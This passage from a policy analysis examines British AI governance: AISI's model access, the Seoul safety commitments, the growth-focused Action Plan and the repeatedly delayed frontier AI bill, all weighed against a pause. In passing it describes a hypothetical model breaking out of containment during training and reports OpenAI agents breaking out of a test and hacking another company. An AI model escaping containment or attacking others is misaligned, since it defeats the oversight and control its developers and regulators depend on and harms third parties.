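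Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, ministers changed little by dropping its focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, was still "deeply concerned". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

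The change matters less to the argument about a pause. Kyle wrote in his letter that the government could not ignore risks that came "from the models themselves", and AISI went on testing for loss of control, the danger that motivates many calls for a halt. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The government was now seeking help from a company whose models it tested, and it needed the company's permission for those tests.

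### The promise made at Seoul

In May 2024, two months before it lost office, Sunak's government obtained a promise from the companies that went much further than testing. Britain and South Korea announced it at their joint summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the first 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also signed, although China had taken no part in the testing agreement at Bletchley. The government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

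Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, check whether its models were approaching them, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. It would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. If no safeguard could reduce the risk that far, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments, which Britain helped to broker, therefore included a conditional halt to development as well as release.

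The condition is met when the risk left after the company has applied every safeguard it can is at or above the threshold. The company sets the threshold and estimates the remaining risk. It should take advice on the threshold from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters "as appropriate", but it does not have to follow the advice. None of the first 16 signatories had its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent signed. Britain had brokered the pledge but therefore had no guaranteed say in any of the thresholds.

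No outsider is responsible for checking whether the companies comply. The companies promised to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments, but could leave out details if publishing them would increase the risk or do disproportionate commercial damage. They were still supposed to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They could also change their approach later if they published their reasons. A company close to its threshold could therefore raise it, explain why and arguably still be keeping its commitments. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but the companies' pledge did not depend on the nations doing so.

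Suppose that the company with the 90-day training run had signed. The text calls for risk assessments during training "as appropriate", so its engineers might well run their test on day 60 and see the model break out. If they thought stronger containment could bring the risk below the threshold, training would continue. The promise requires a halt only if the company's own staff conclude that no safeguard would be enough, and they would be making that judgment after the company had already paid for 60 days of expensive computing.

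No company is known to have abandoned a model, or stopped training one, because it crossed a threshold set under this pledge. The nearest case came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes how Anthropic gave the model to selected technology and security companies to help them fix such flaws. The restriction probably cost Anthropic sales, but Anthropic did not stop development, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards.

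Perhaps no model has yet been dangerous enough to trigger the promise. The safeguards may have worked, or the companies may have set their thresholds too high. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they depend on the companies for most of the evidence.

### The complaint against Google DeepMind

The best-known dispute over the pledge was about Google's safety reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them, as TIME reported.

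On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tested each model and when, but it does not ask for a pause.

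Google DeepMind said in a statement for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks by AISI and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But the company told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release. In April, a Google executive had attributed the missing report to the release being "experimental". By then Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

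The parliamentarians had a good case, though they read the Seoul pledge more strictly than its wording allows. The pledge sets no deadline for safety reports. Companies must assess risks before deployment but need to consider outside test results only "as appropriate", so giving AISI the model late did not clearly break the pledge. The delay is much harder to reconcile with the Bletchley agreement, in which Google had accepted government testing before and after release. Google's weakest point was its silence about who had tested the model, because companies are supposed to explain under the Seoul pledge how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk. Google explained this only after journalists and parliamentarians pressed it to.

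Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. Google was not alone. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a safety report when the letter appeared. If companies and parliamentarians can disagree for months over whether a document was late, it is hard to see who would make a company abandon a model worth billions.

### Goodwill or law

AISI's access to models has varied with the companies' willingness to grant it. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to allow pre-release testing of their models had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access had improved by July 2026, when Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

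He used this record to defend the voluntary system. He argued that the important thing was for Britain to see models before release, and that it was the only country outside the United States with such access to those three companies' closed models. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained early access by law. The companies were not incorporated in Britain and did not train their models there, so ministers had limited power over them. The companies cooperated because AISI's staff were good at the work. Anyone proposing a law therefore had to show that it would not put this access at risk.

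Maynard replied that the access was not as good as it sounded. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but he also called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous".

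He was soon proved right on that point. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time AISI had missed the early tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no reason, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, as TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also noted. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, although in January ministers had refused to discuss which models AISI could see.

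The Mythos 5.1 case is strong evidence against relying on goodwill alone, but weaker evidence that a law would have worked, because Anthropic could have kept the model out of Britain. The American government had also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, and no British law could have overruled that. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

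Narayan's argument is strongest against a law that would replace voluntary cooperation. Companies now give AISI early versions of their models and let it turn off their filters, and a company compelled by law might hand over only what was required. But Parliament could keep those arrangements and let AISI demand a model only when a company refused. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, so the risk to existing access looks smaller than Narayan suggested. A company that dislikes the power could still delay its British release.

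A law would also cover companies that have never cooperated much. According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in May 2026 whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, because AISI's early tests had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. But AISI may not have tested Grok early, since xAI was not among the companies that Narayan listed in July as giving Britain early access.

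Parliament might also want clearer duties for AISI. The business committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a proposed date, which fell in a recess. Its chair complained about this to AISI's director in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026).

Narayan's position has shifted a little. In February 2026 a peer contrasted AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet and that he had "seen no reason" to redesign AISI to improve its access, though he would keep the question under review, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July he was saying that a statutory footing might at some point be "a helpful improvement". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*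 (2026) records its chair asking him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents broke out of a test that month and hacked another company.

Such a law would have to define what AISI could demand. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) pointed out that it would have to say whether tests covered the model alone or the whole agent, since a model may behave quite differently once it can use tools, passwords and the internet. The law would also need to give testers enough time and cover models that a company uses internally for months before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to go further and create a regulator that could set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). With only a right of access, AISI could insist on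 seeing a dangerous model but could not stop the company from releasing it.

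## Growth as a reason against limits: the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Narayan feared that AISI might lose the companies' goodwill if it gained legal powers. The Starmer government also courted those companies because it believed that building and using more AI would make Britain safer as well as richer. It reasoned that a country with its own AI industry would have some say over the technology. If that is right, a pause would make Britain less safe as well as slow its growth.

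Liz Kendall, then science secretary, gave the fullest version of this view on 28 April 2026 in a speech to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that pausing AI would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. "If we retreat from progress we retreat from the world," she said, and other nations would then exploit AI to Britain's disadvantage. She was defending a policy that dated from January 2025.

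### Fifty recommendations

Within days of the 2024 election, Labour commissioned a plan for AI from Matt Clifford, the investor who had negotiated for Sunak at Bletchley. The government published it as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations concern the foundations of an AI industry, such as computing power, data and skills, or the use of AI in public services and business. Only the last is about creating British companies at the frontier. It proposes a state unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in them and help them find data, staff and computing power.

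Clifford presented this as a bet. He admitted that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years, but judged the risks of investing too little "much greater than the risks from the opposite". He argued that Britain would still benefit from existing AI if progress slowed, but that if progress continued and Britain had no stake in the technology, others would make the decisions about science and work "entirely outside our borders". He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with companies that gave it influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI.

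The government's response, also headed *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2025), agreed to 47 recommendations and partly agreed to two, which concerned a licensed collection of British media for training AI and visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On the most contentious recommendation, a change to copyright law, it referred to a consultation. The law firm BCLP (2025) nonetheless wrote that the government had declared it would implement all 50. Starmer's foreword, which promised to make Britain "an AI superpower", was more ambitious than the plan itself. Clifford had called Britain "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation".

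### What Clifford wrote about safety

Clifford wrote that the government must protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He also wanted ministers to preserve Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which he considered an advantage over stricter countries. He did not mention extinction, loss of control or any kind of halt.

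He nevertheless recommended expanding AISI's research. He also said it was essential for the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, with rules that preserved the trust AISI had built with companies. Ministers agreed and promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models, but then delayed it.

Other recommendations would loosen rules. Clifford wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI. If that failed, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products and override sector rules. This would affect products in use, such as medical software or drones, but not the training of frontier models.

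Reactions to the plan varied. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on data policy, wrote that it backed AI "to the hilt", but also pointed to gaps (ODI). BCLP complained that the government's response had not clarified the rules on AI. A year later, the trade body techUK saw evidence that the government was treating AI as a national priority (*Delivery must now be the focus*, 2026). Kendall treated growth in AI as a security policy, which had some basis in the plan. Clifford wrote that by 2030 British companies at the frontier "may be a critical pillar of our national and economic security", but he did not explain how Britain would turn a stake in such a company into safer AI.

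### A compute target beside a compute cap

Clifford's most concrete target was to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government agreed. The resource is a group of public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. The infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2026) put AI computing capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030.

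An exaFLOP here means 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the target is a speed, whereas a compute cap limits the total operations in a single training run. The time a run would take relates the two: T = C / (R × u), where C is the total operations in the run, R is the rated speed of the machines and u is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The table assumes that u is 40% and that every machine works on the same run.

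| Public AI capacity | Time to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations | Time to finish the imagined company's run (6 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 exaFLOPs (2024) | 4 years | 24 years |
| 21 exaFLOPs (2025) | 4½ months | 2¼ years |
| 420 exaFLOPs (2030 target) | 7 days | 6 weeks |

Real runs would take longer, because the machines are in different cities and many projects share them. Even so, meeting the 2030 target would give the state enough computing power for runs that a cap might forbid. The government could still meet the target under a cap by running only smaller projects on the machines. It could also impose a cap on its own computers without a new law, since officials decide who uses them.

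The expansion would not put Britain at the frontier. Clifford assumed that computing needs would keep growing fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold over five years. A twentyfold expansion would therefore leave public capacity about fifty times further behind those needs than when it started. He called this having to "run to stand still". In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), given that January, Kendall said that Britain should try to win the race to adopt AI rather than try to outrun the United States or China on data centres. A cap on training would hardly affect that race, because people would be adopting models that already existed.

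### What the government had built by late 2026

The government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2026), counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that ministers had met only half of the actions on regulation.

Ministers had chosen five AI Growth Zones, one each in Oxfordshire, north-east England and Lanarkshire, and two in Wales. The Oxfordshire site, at Culham, was to start with 100 megawatts of capacity and might grow to 500. The progress report credited the five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. A day earlier, Kendall had credited four zones with £100 billion and more than 10,000 jobs, so such totals are a poor guide to actual construction. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) similarly complained that the money had arrived but the infrastructure might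 not be keeping up. Work continued under Burnham. In August the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) also announced that the computer maker Dell would set up a Scottish base.

Public computing made more measurable progress. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025, and the government planned to increase capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. It also promised £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Altogether it committed £2 billion to expanding compute, about eight times the £240 million that AISI received in the 2025 spending review.

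The fund that Clifford had proposed opened on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million, according to Kendall's *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026). Its first investments were in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading scientist formerly at DeepMind. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported that in June Starmer announced a plan for sovereign computing and £1.1 billion for the chip industry. The policy of growth continued after Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. Burnham kept the fund, and in November the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reported an investment in the chip designer Fractile. A few weeks earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had combined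 support for home-grown companies with measures against AI threats.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025, a month after publishing the plan, Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States also declined. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union.

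Signing would not have slowed anyone's AI development, because the text contains no pause, cap or danger threshold (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories wanted AI to be open, ethical, safe and environmentally sustainable, and only noted the voluntary commitments companies had made at the earlier summits.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the official reasons for not signing the declaration in a written answer on 26 February. The government agreed with much of it but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). The minister responsible for AI said only that there were parts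 the government "didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025).

There was also speculation that Britain had refused to sign the declaration mainly to side with Washington. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Downing Street denied following the Americans, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and the minister Alex Norris repeated the denial in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. The Law Gazette suggested that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it found the text too vague and the Trump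 administration because it disliked regulation.

The official account is believable, since Kyle renamed AISI to emphasise security three days later. But ministers never gave specifics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Lord Vallance offered to write to her with the details. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), gave a different peer almost the same explanation the government had given in February. The Bletchley declaration, which Britain had promoted, also contained little on practical governance. Ministers may have wanted a stronger text on security, or to avoid friction with Washington, or both, and none of their explanations shows which mattered more.

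Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe AI at risk. His concern about diplomacy is fair, but nobody in Paris had proposed a limit on AI for Britain to reject.

### Deals with Washington and with companies

Britain and the United States agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as based on an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. On AI, the two governments would carry out joint research, promote exports of models and data centres, develop standards together and align their policies. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

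None of these terms would slow development, and most would help it spread. The memorandum is informal and would not prevent a British cap, but its promise to align policy might make one harder to introduce if Washington objected. American political pressure is the more serious constraint. Talks on the deal stalled and then partly restarted in February 2026, but the governments still disagreed about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The United States later threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduced digital taxes, and it would probably also fight a limit on its leading AI companies. Kendall told RUSI in April that Britain remained committed to the deal.

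Defence cooperation with the United States has also grown. Under a partnership announced in September 2026, a Ministry of Defence AI taskforce will work with the Pentagon's AI office to develop systems that both countries' forces can use, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership extends the use of AI but sets no limit on how capable the underlying models may become.

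The government's agreements with companies have mostly aimed to get more people using AI. Its agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 concerned public services. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others joined a partnership to teach AI skills to 7.5 million workers by 2030, a goal that Kendall raised to 10 million. The Seoul commitments, made before Labour took office, therefore remain the closest thing to a company promise about the pace of development.

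### Whether restraint would make Britain less safe

Kendall and Clifford did not set out their case in steps, but it depends on these:

1. A country has influence over AI only if it has an AI industry that others need.
2. Limits on development drive investment in that industry elsewhere.
3. Other countries would not stop.
4. A British limit would therefore leave AI just as dangerous while giving Britain less say over it.

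Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, used a version of this argument in January 2026. A minister who accepts it faces no trade-off, because restraint appears harmful on both counts.

Yet the clearest case of British influence over AI came from AISI, a government body, rather than from industry. Kendall told RUSI that AISI's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos had won praise around the world and that many countries wanted to work with Britain on the dangers. Clifford likewise called AISI's success "a significant and growing source of international influence". Britain earned this influence by hiring good testers. Google DeepMind's late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that having a laboratory in London does not guarantee influence.

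Kendall's argument gained support in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. Expertise alone had not made Britain indispensable. Kendall wanted the country to become a "keystone" of the world's technology, and a British chip that every laboratory needed might make it one. She said that winning 5% of the market for AI chips would bring in $50 billion. But Fractile and its British rivals are young companies, so any leverage from chips is probably years away. Kendall spoke of using influence to set standards for how people deploy AI, but did not suggest using it to limit what companies develop.

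Investors might well leave if Britain alone imposed a cap, because American companies can build their data centres elsewhere. However, Clifford himself wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and ministers promised their frontier law partly to "help kickstart growth". In 2025, the year of that promise, investment raised by British AI companies rose from £3.3 billion to £6 billion. The promise did not scare investors away, but this is weak evidence because they had no draft law to react to.

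The economic cost of a limit also depends on what it covers. Britain trains few frontier models, because the leading American companies train theirs elsewhere. Clifford conceded these companies were so far ahead that the market alone could not be expected to fund a new challenger, especially in the next two or three years. A pause on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have switched off the software that helps the NHS read a third of its chest X-rays, or the tools councils use for planning. Kendall said the choice was not "between a world that has AI and one that does not". The Future of Life Institute's signatories had not asked anyone to give up existing AI, so they could have agreed with her.

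For now, a British pause would hurt British companies less than "double betrayal" implies. The harm would be greater if Sovereign AI succeeded, because the state would then own shares in companies that a pause might hurt.

In January Kendall said Britain would keep its foot "firmly on the accelerator, because that is what other countries are doing". She was right that other countries were racing, and Vance's speech in Paris suggests that Washington would have refused a moratorium in 2025. But every country in a race can give the same reason for not slowing down, and how countries behave without an agreement is poor evidence of how they would behave under one, especially one that let them check on rivals. Kendall's own figures support Clifford's earlier picture of an industry concentrated enough to inspect. She told RUSI that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power,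 up from about 60% a year earlier. She repeated the 70% figure at London Tech Week in June, though she used it to argue for British leverage.

The most serious problem is that no country benefits from an AI system that nobody can control. Clifford's bet covers two futures, one in which progress slows and one in which it continues and rewards those with a stake. It omits the possibility Sunak had raised at the Royal Society, that progress continues and developers lose control. A British share in the company responsible would then be worthless. Kendall's warning that other nations would exploit AI to their advantage assumes that they could control it.

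The government could answer that a unilateral British pause would not prevent such a disaster, because companies would go on training the same models abroad. That answer would not apply to an international moratorium that the main developers obeyed. Such a moratorium might also reduce British growth by less than a unilateral pause would, because no rival would pull ahead while Britain waited. The argument from growth is therefore a good one against pausing alone, but it gives ministers little reason not to seek an international moratorium.

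## The promised law on the most powerful models

Labour won the 2024 election promising to regulate AI companies, including some it later courted to boost economic growth. Ministers planned to make the voluntary testing of frontier models a legal duty. People often confuse this duty with a power to halt AI development. The government had not introduced a bill to create the duty by early December 2026.

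### The manifesto and the first King's Speech

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models". After the election, in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026) called this wording "somewhat more tentative" in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

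*The King's Speech 2024* (2024), published by the Prime Minister's Office, gives no bill title after the sentence about this law, so the government had announced an aim rather than a bill. The law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the briefing notes printed with the speech did not indicate what the requirements would be.

The press had widely reported that the speech would include an AI bill, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, and the newsletter Transformer noted reports that civil servants had already started drafting one. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, guessed that the bill was left out because the text wasn't ready or because ministers wanted to consult further on the harder questions.

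### Two years of postponement

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, gave the first date for the law in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate the following year, within the same parliamentary session, as Tech Monitor reported. According to Computing, he also assured technology companies that the bill would cover only the most advanced models and would not become a "Christmas tree bill", one loaded with unrelated measures.

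In January 2025 the government told the Commons science committee that AI needed its own law and that a consultation would follow "shortly" (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). On 10 February Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that ministers "remain committed" to legislation (Hansard). The next day he told the committee that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. He said the consultation would now come "in due course" (the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025)).

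On 29 April Vallance promised the consultation "later this year". Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former AI minister, asked about the planned law's scope, timing and purpose, and Vallance answered only on scope. According to Hansard, he said the law would address artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI". Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. That reading may be too strong, since "cutting-edge AI" could cover models already on sale. But a law aimed mainly at general intelligence would be easier to put off than one aimed at existing models.

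In June Kyle postponed the bill until the next session, at least a year away, and widened it to cover copyright as well as safety, as Tech Monitor reported. This brought it closer to the kind of multi-issue bill he had earlier ruled out. Lewis Silkin told clients in July not to expect any AI legislation soon. The consultation promised for 2025 did not appear, and a Labour peer was still asking for its launch date the following June.

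Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and promised the science committee appropriate legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation. This promise was looser than the manifesto's because it depended on someone finding a gap. In February 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether the government had finished looking for gaps. He replied that he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He pointed instead to online safety, where ministers had found that the law might not cover some chatbots and had asked Parliament for powers to include them.

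### Whether the bill could have stopped a training run

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, the science department wanted the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

The second change would have done more to protect AISI than to give it new powers. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, later said this protection mattered because AISI was only a unit within a department, so a future government that shared President Trump's view of AI could repurpose it or close it overnight. He proposed a bill to put AISI's testing role into law and have AISI advise on whether Britain should ban AI systems designed by other AI systems, but the bill did not win a place in Parliament's ballot for private members' bills.

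Ministers never published a draft of their own bill, so this section relies on their descriptions of it. The table applies each description to the imagined company whose model breaks out on day 60.

| When | What companies would have to do | Effect on the imagined run |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, in opposition | Tell the government about planned systems above a certain capability and share test results | Officials know about the run before it starts, but the company needs no permission |
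| June 2024, in opposition | Release their safety data | Officials may learn about the breakout |
| November and December 2024 | Keep the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, with no stricter conditions on testing | The company must stop only if it decides that no safeguard is enough |
| April 2025 | Unspecified duties concerning artificial general intelligence and cutting-edge AI | Unknown |

Kyle described the first two versions of the law. Bird & Bird reported the February plan, and Harbottle & Lewis quoted his June remark that Labour would "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". Both plans were limited to giving the government information.

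The version from late 2024 came closest to a halt. A minister told the Lords on 21 November that the law would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). *The UK's new AI Bill*, by the law firm RPC, highlights the companies' promise at Seoul to abandon a model if no safeguard was enough. If Parliament had copied that promise into law, Britain would have had a conditional halt on development, because it would have been illegal for a company to carry on with such a model.

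But under the Seoul text the company sets the threshold and estimates the risk. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that Kyle told MPs in December 2024 that developers would face no stricter safety-testing conditions once the voluntary system became law. His assurance was about testing, so it does not settle who would have set the thresholds, but no minister is known to have suggested that officials would set them or overrule a company's estimate. Without the power to do either, the government could not have stopped the run on day 60 against the company's judgment.

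Labour's plans were therefore weaker in this respect than one option Sunak's ministers had considered in July 2023, the licensing of large training runs. They were also very different from a pause, and a minister could consistently have supported the bill while opposing a pause. Dropping the bill is thus weak evidence of the government's view on pausing. Officials cannot stop training runs they do not know about, so Kyle's first plan would still have helped a later government that wanted a pause.

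### The 2026 King's Speech and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention artificial intelligence. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills, none of which would regulate the developers of frontier models. The list includes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, on protecting essential services from attack, and the Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers later cited when peers asked about AI.

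The Regulating for Growth Bill would give existing regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive a stronger duty to consider economic growth, and would require them to report on how they carried it out. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" to tell a regulator what growth means in its field. The regulators would keep their safety and environmental duties.

The bill would also create "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of products that current rules obstruct. For example, if existing law made an AI medical device hard to test on patients, the government could relax or suspend the relevant rule for a trial, with protections for patients and workers. If the trial went well, it could quickly make the change permanent. Clifford had suggested something similar in his action plan.

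According to the briefing notes, the bill is "not about deregulation". But Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that a successful trial could lead to a law being permanently set aside. He also said the bill risked becoming a "Henry VIII power grab", in which ministers could alter Acts of Parliament without a new Act.

The bill would loosen rules on the use of AI products, so it has very little to do with the 2024 pledge to place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. The government could have passed both. Its thinking by 2026 shows in the briefing notes, which claim that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. The notes do not separate the two causes, and a law limited to a handful of frontier developers would have exempted almost all of those start-ups.

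### The Lords debates of June and July 2026

On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened an hour-long debate on whether Britain needed an AI law covering every sector. His concerns included software rejecting job applicants without their knowledge, so he wanted a much broader law than Labour had pledged. Hansard shows that most speakers favoured some kind of additional regulation.

Two Labour peers brought the debate back to frontier models. Lord Watson of Invergowrie asked why ministers had dropped the pledge in favour of what he called a weaker approach. He said that Claude Mythos had shown that serious risks could begin during development, and that a company more interested in profit might have released such a model to everyone. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden asked when the consultation would begin, and whether ministers would regulate development, require testing before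 release and accept the case for an oversight body. Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed new rules. He took Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to AISI for testing as proof that companies had a commercial incentive to put safety first. He also feared that red tape would favour large firms over new ones. Three months later, Anthropic weakened his example by launching Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. His point about small firms is a fair objection to Holmes's bill but hardly applies to a law for the largest developers. Another Conservative, Lord Markham, thought Britain would be holding itself back unless every country, and every terrorist group, accepted the same rules. That is a serious argument against a pause by Britain alone, but it is less persuasive against compulsory testing,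 which need not slow British companies much.

Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd described the Regulating for Growth Bill and said that ministers had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would support safe innovation with AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative who did not himself want a single AI regulator, asked her to explain why the government had changed its approach. Lloyd said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood their own sectors, so the government preferred to regulate at the point of use.

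This answered Holmes reasonably but did not answer Watson, because no sector regulator oversees the training of frontier models. During the debate, Lloyd did not answer Alexander's question about the consultation.

Peers pressed the government again on 16 July, four days before Burnham took office. One pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to cooperate and asked when regulation would come. The minister cited the growth bill and said "we will legislate where we need to", according to the Lords proceedings. Another peer said that Australia was adopting mandatory AI standards and asked whether Britain would follow. The minister listed investments in infrastructure and skills, then defended context-based regulation. When Holmes asked whether an AI bill would solve the problems of a sector-by-sector approach, she said that ministers would keep looking for gaps and "act if we need to".

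By then Labour had come to roughly the same position as Sunak's government in February 2024, except that Sunak's ministers had published their conditions for legislating. In July, the minister did not say what evidence would persuade the government to act.

### Explanations for the delay

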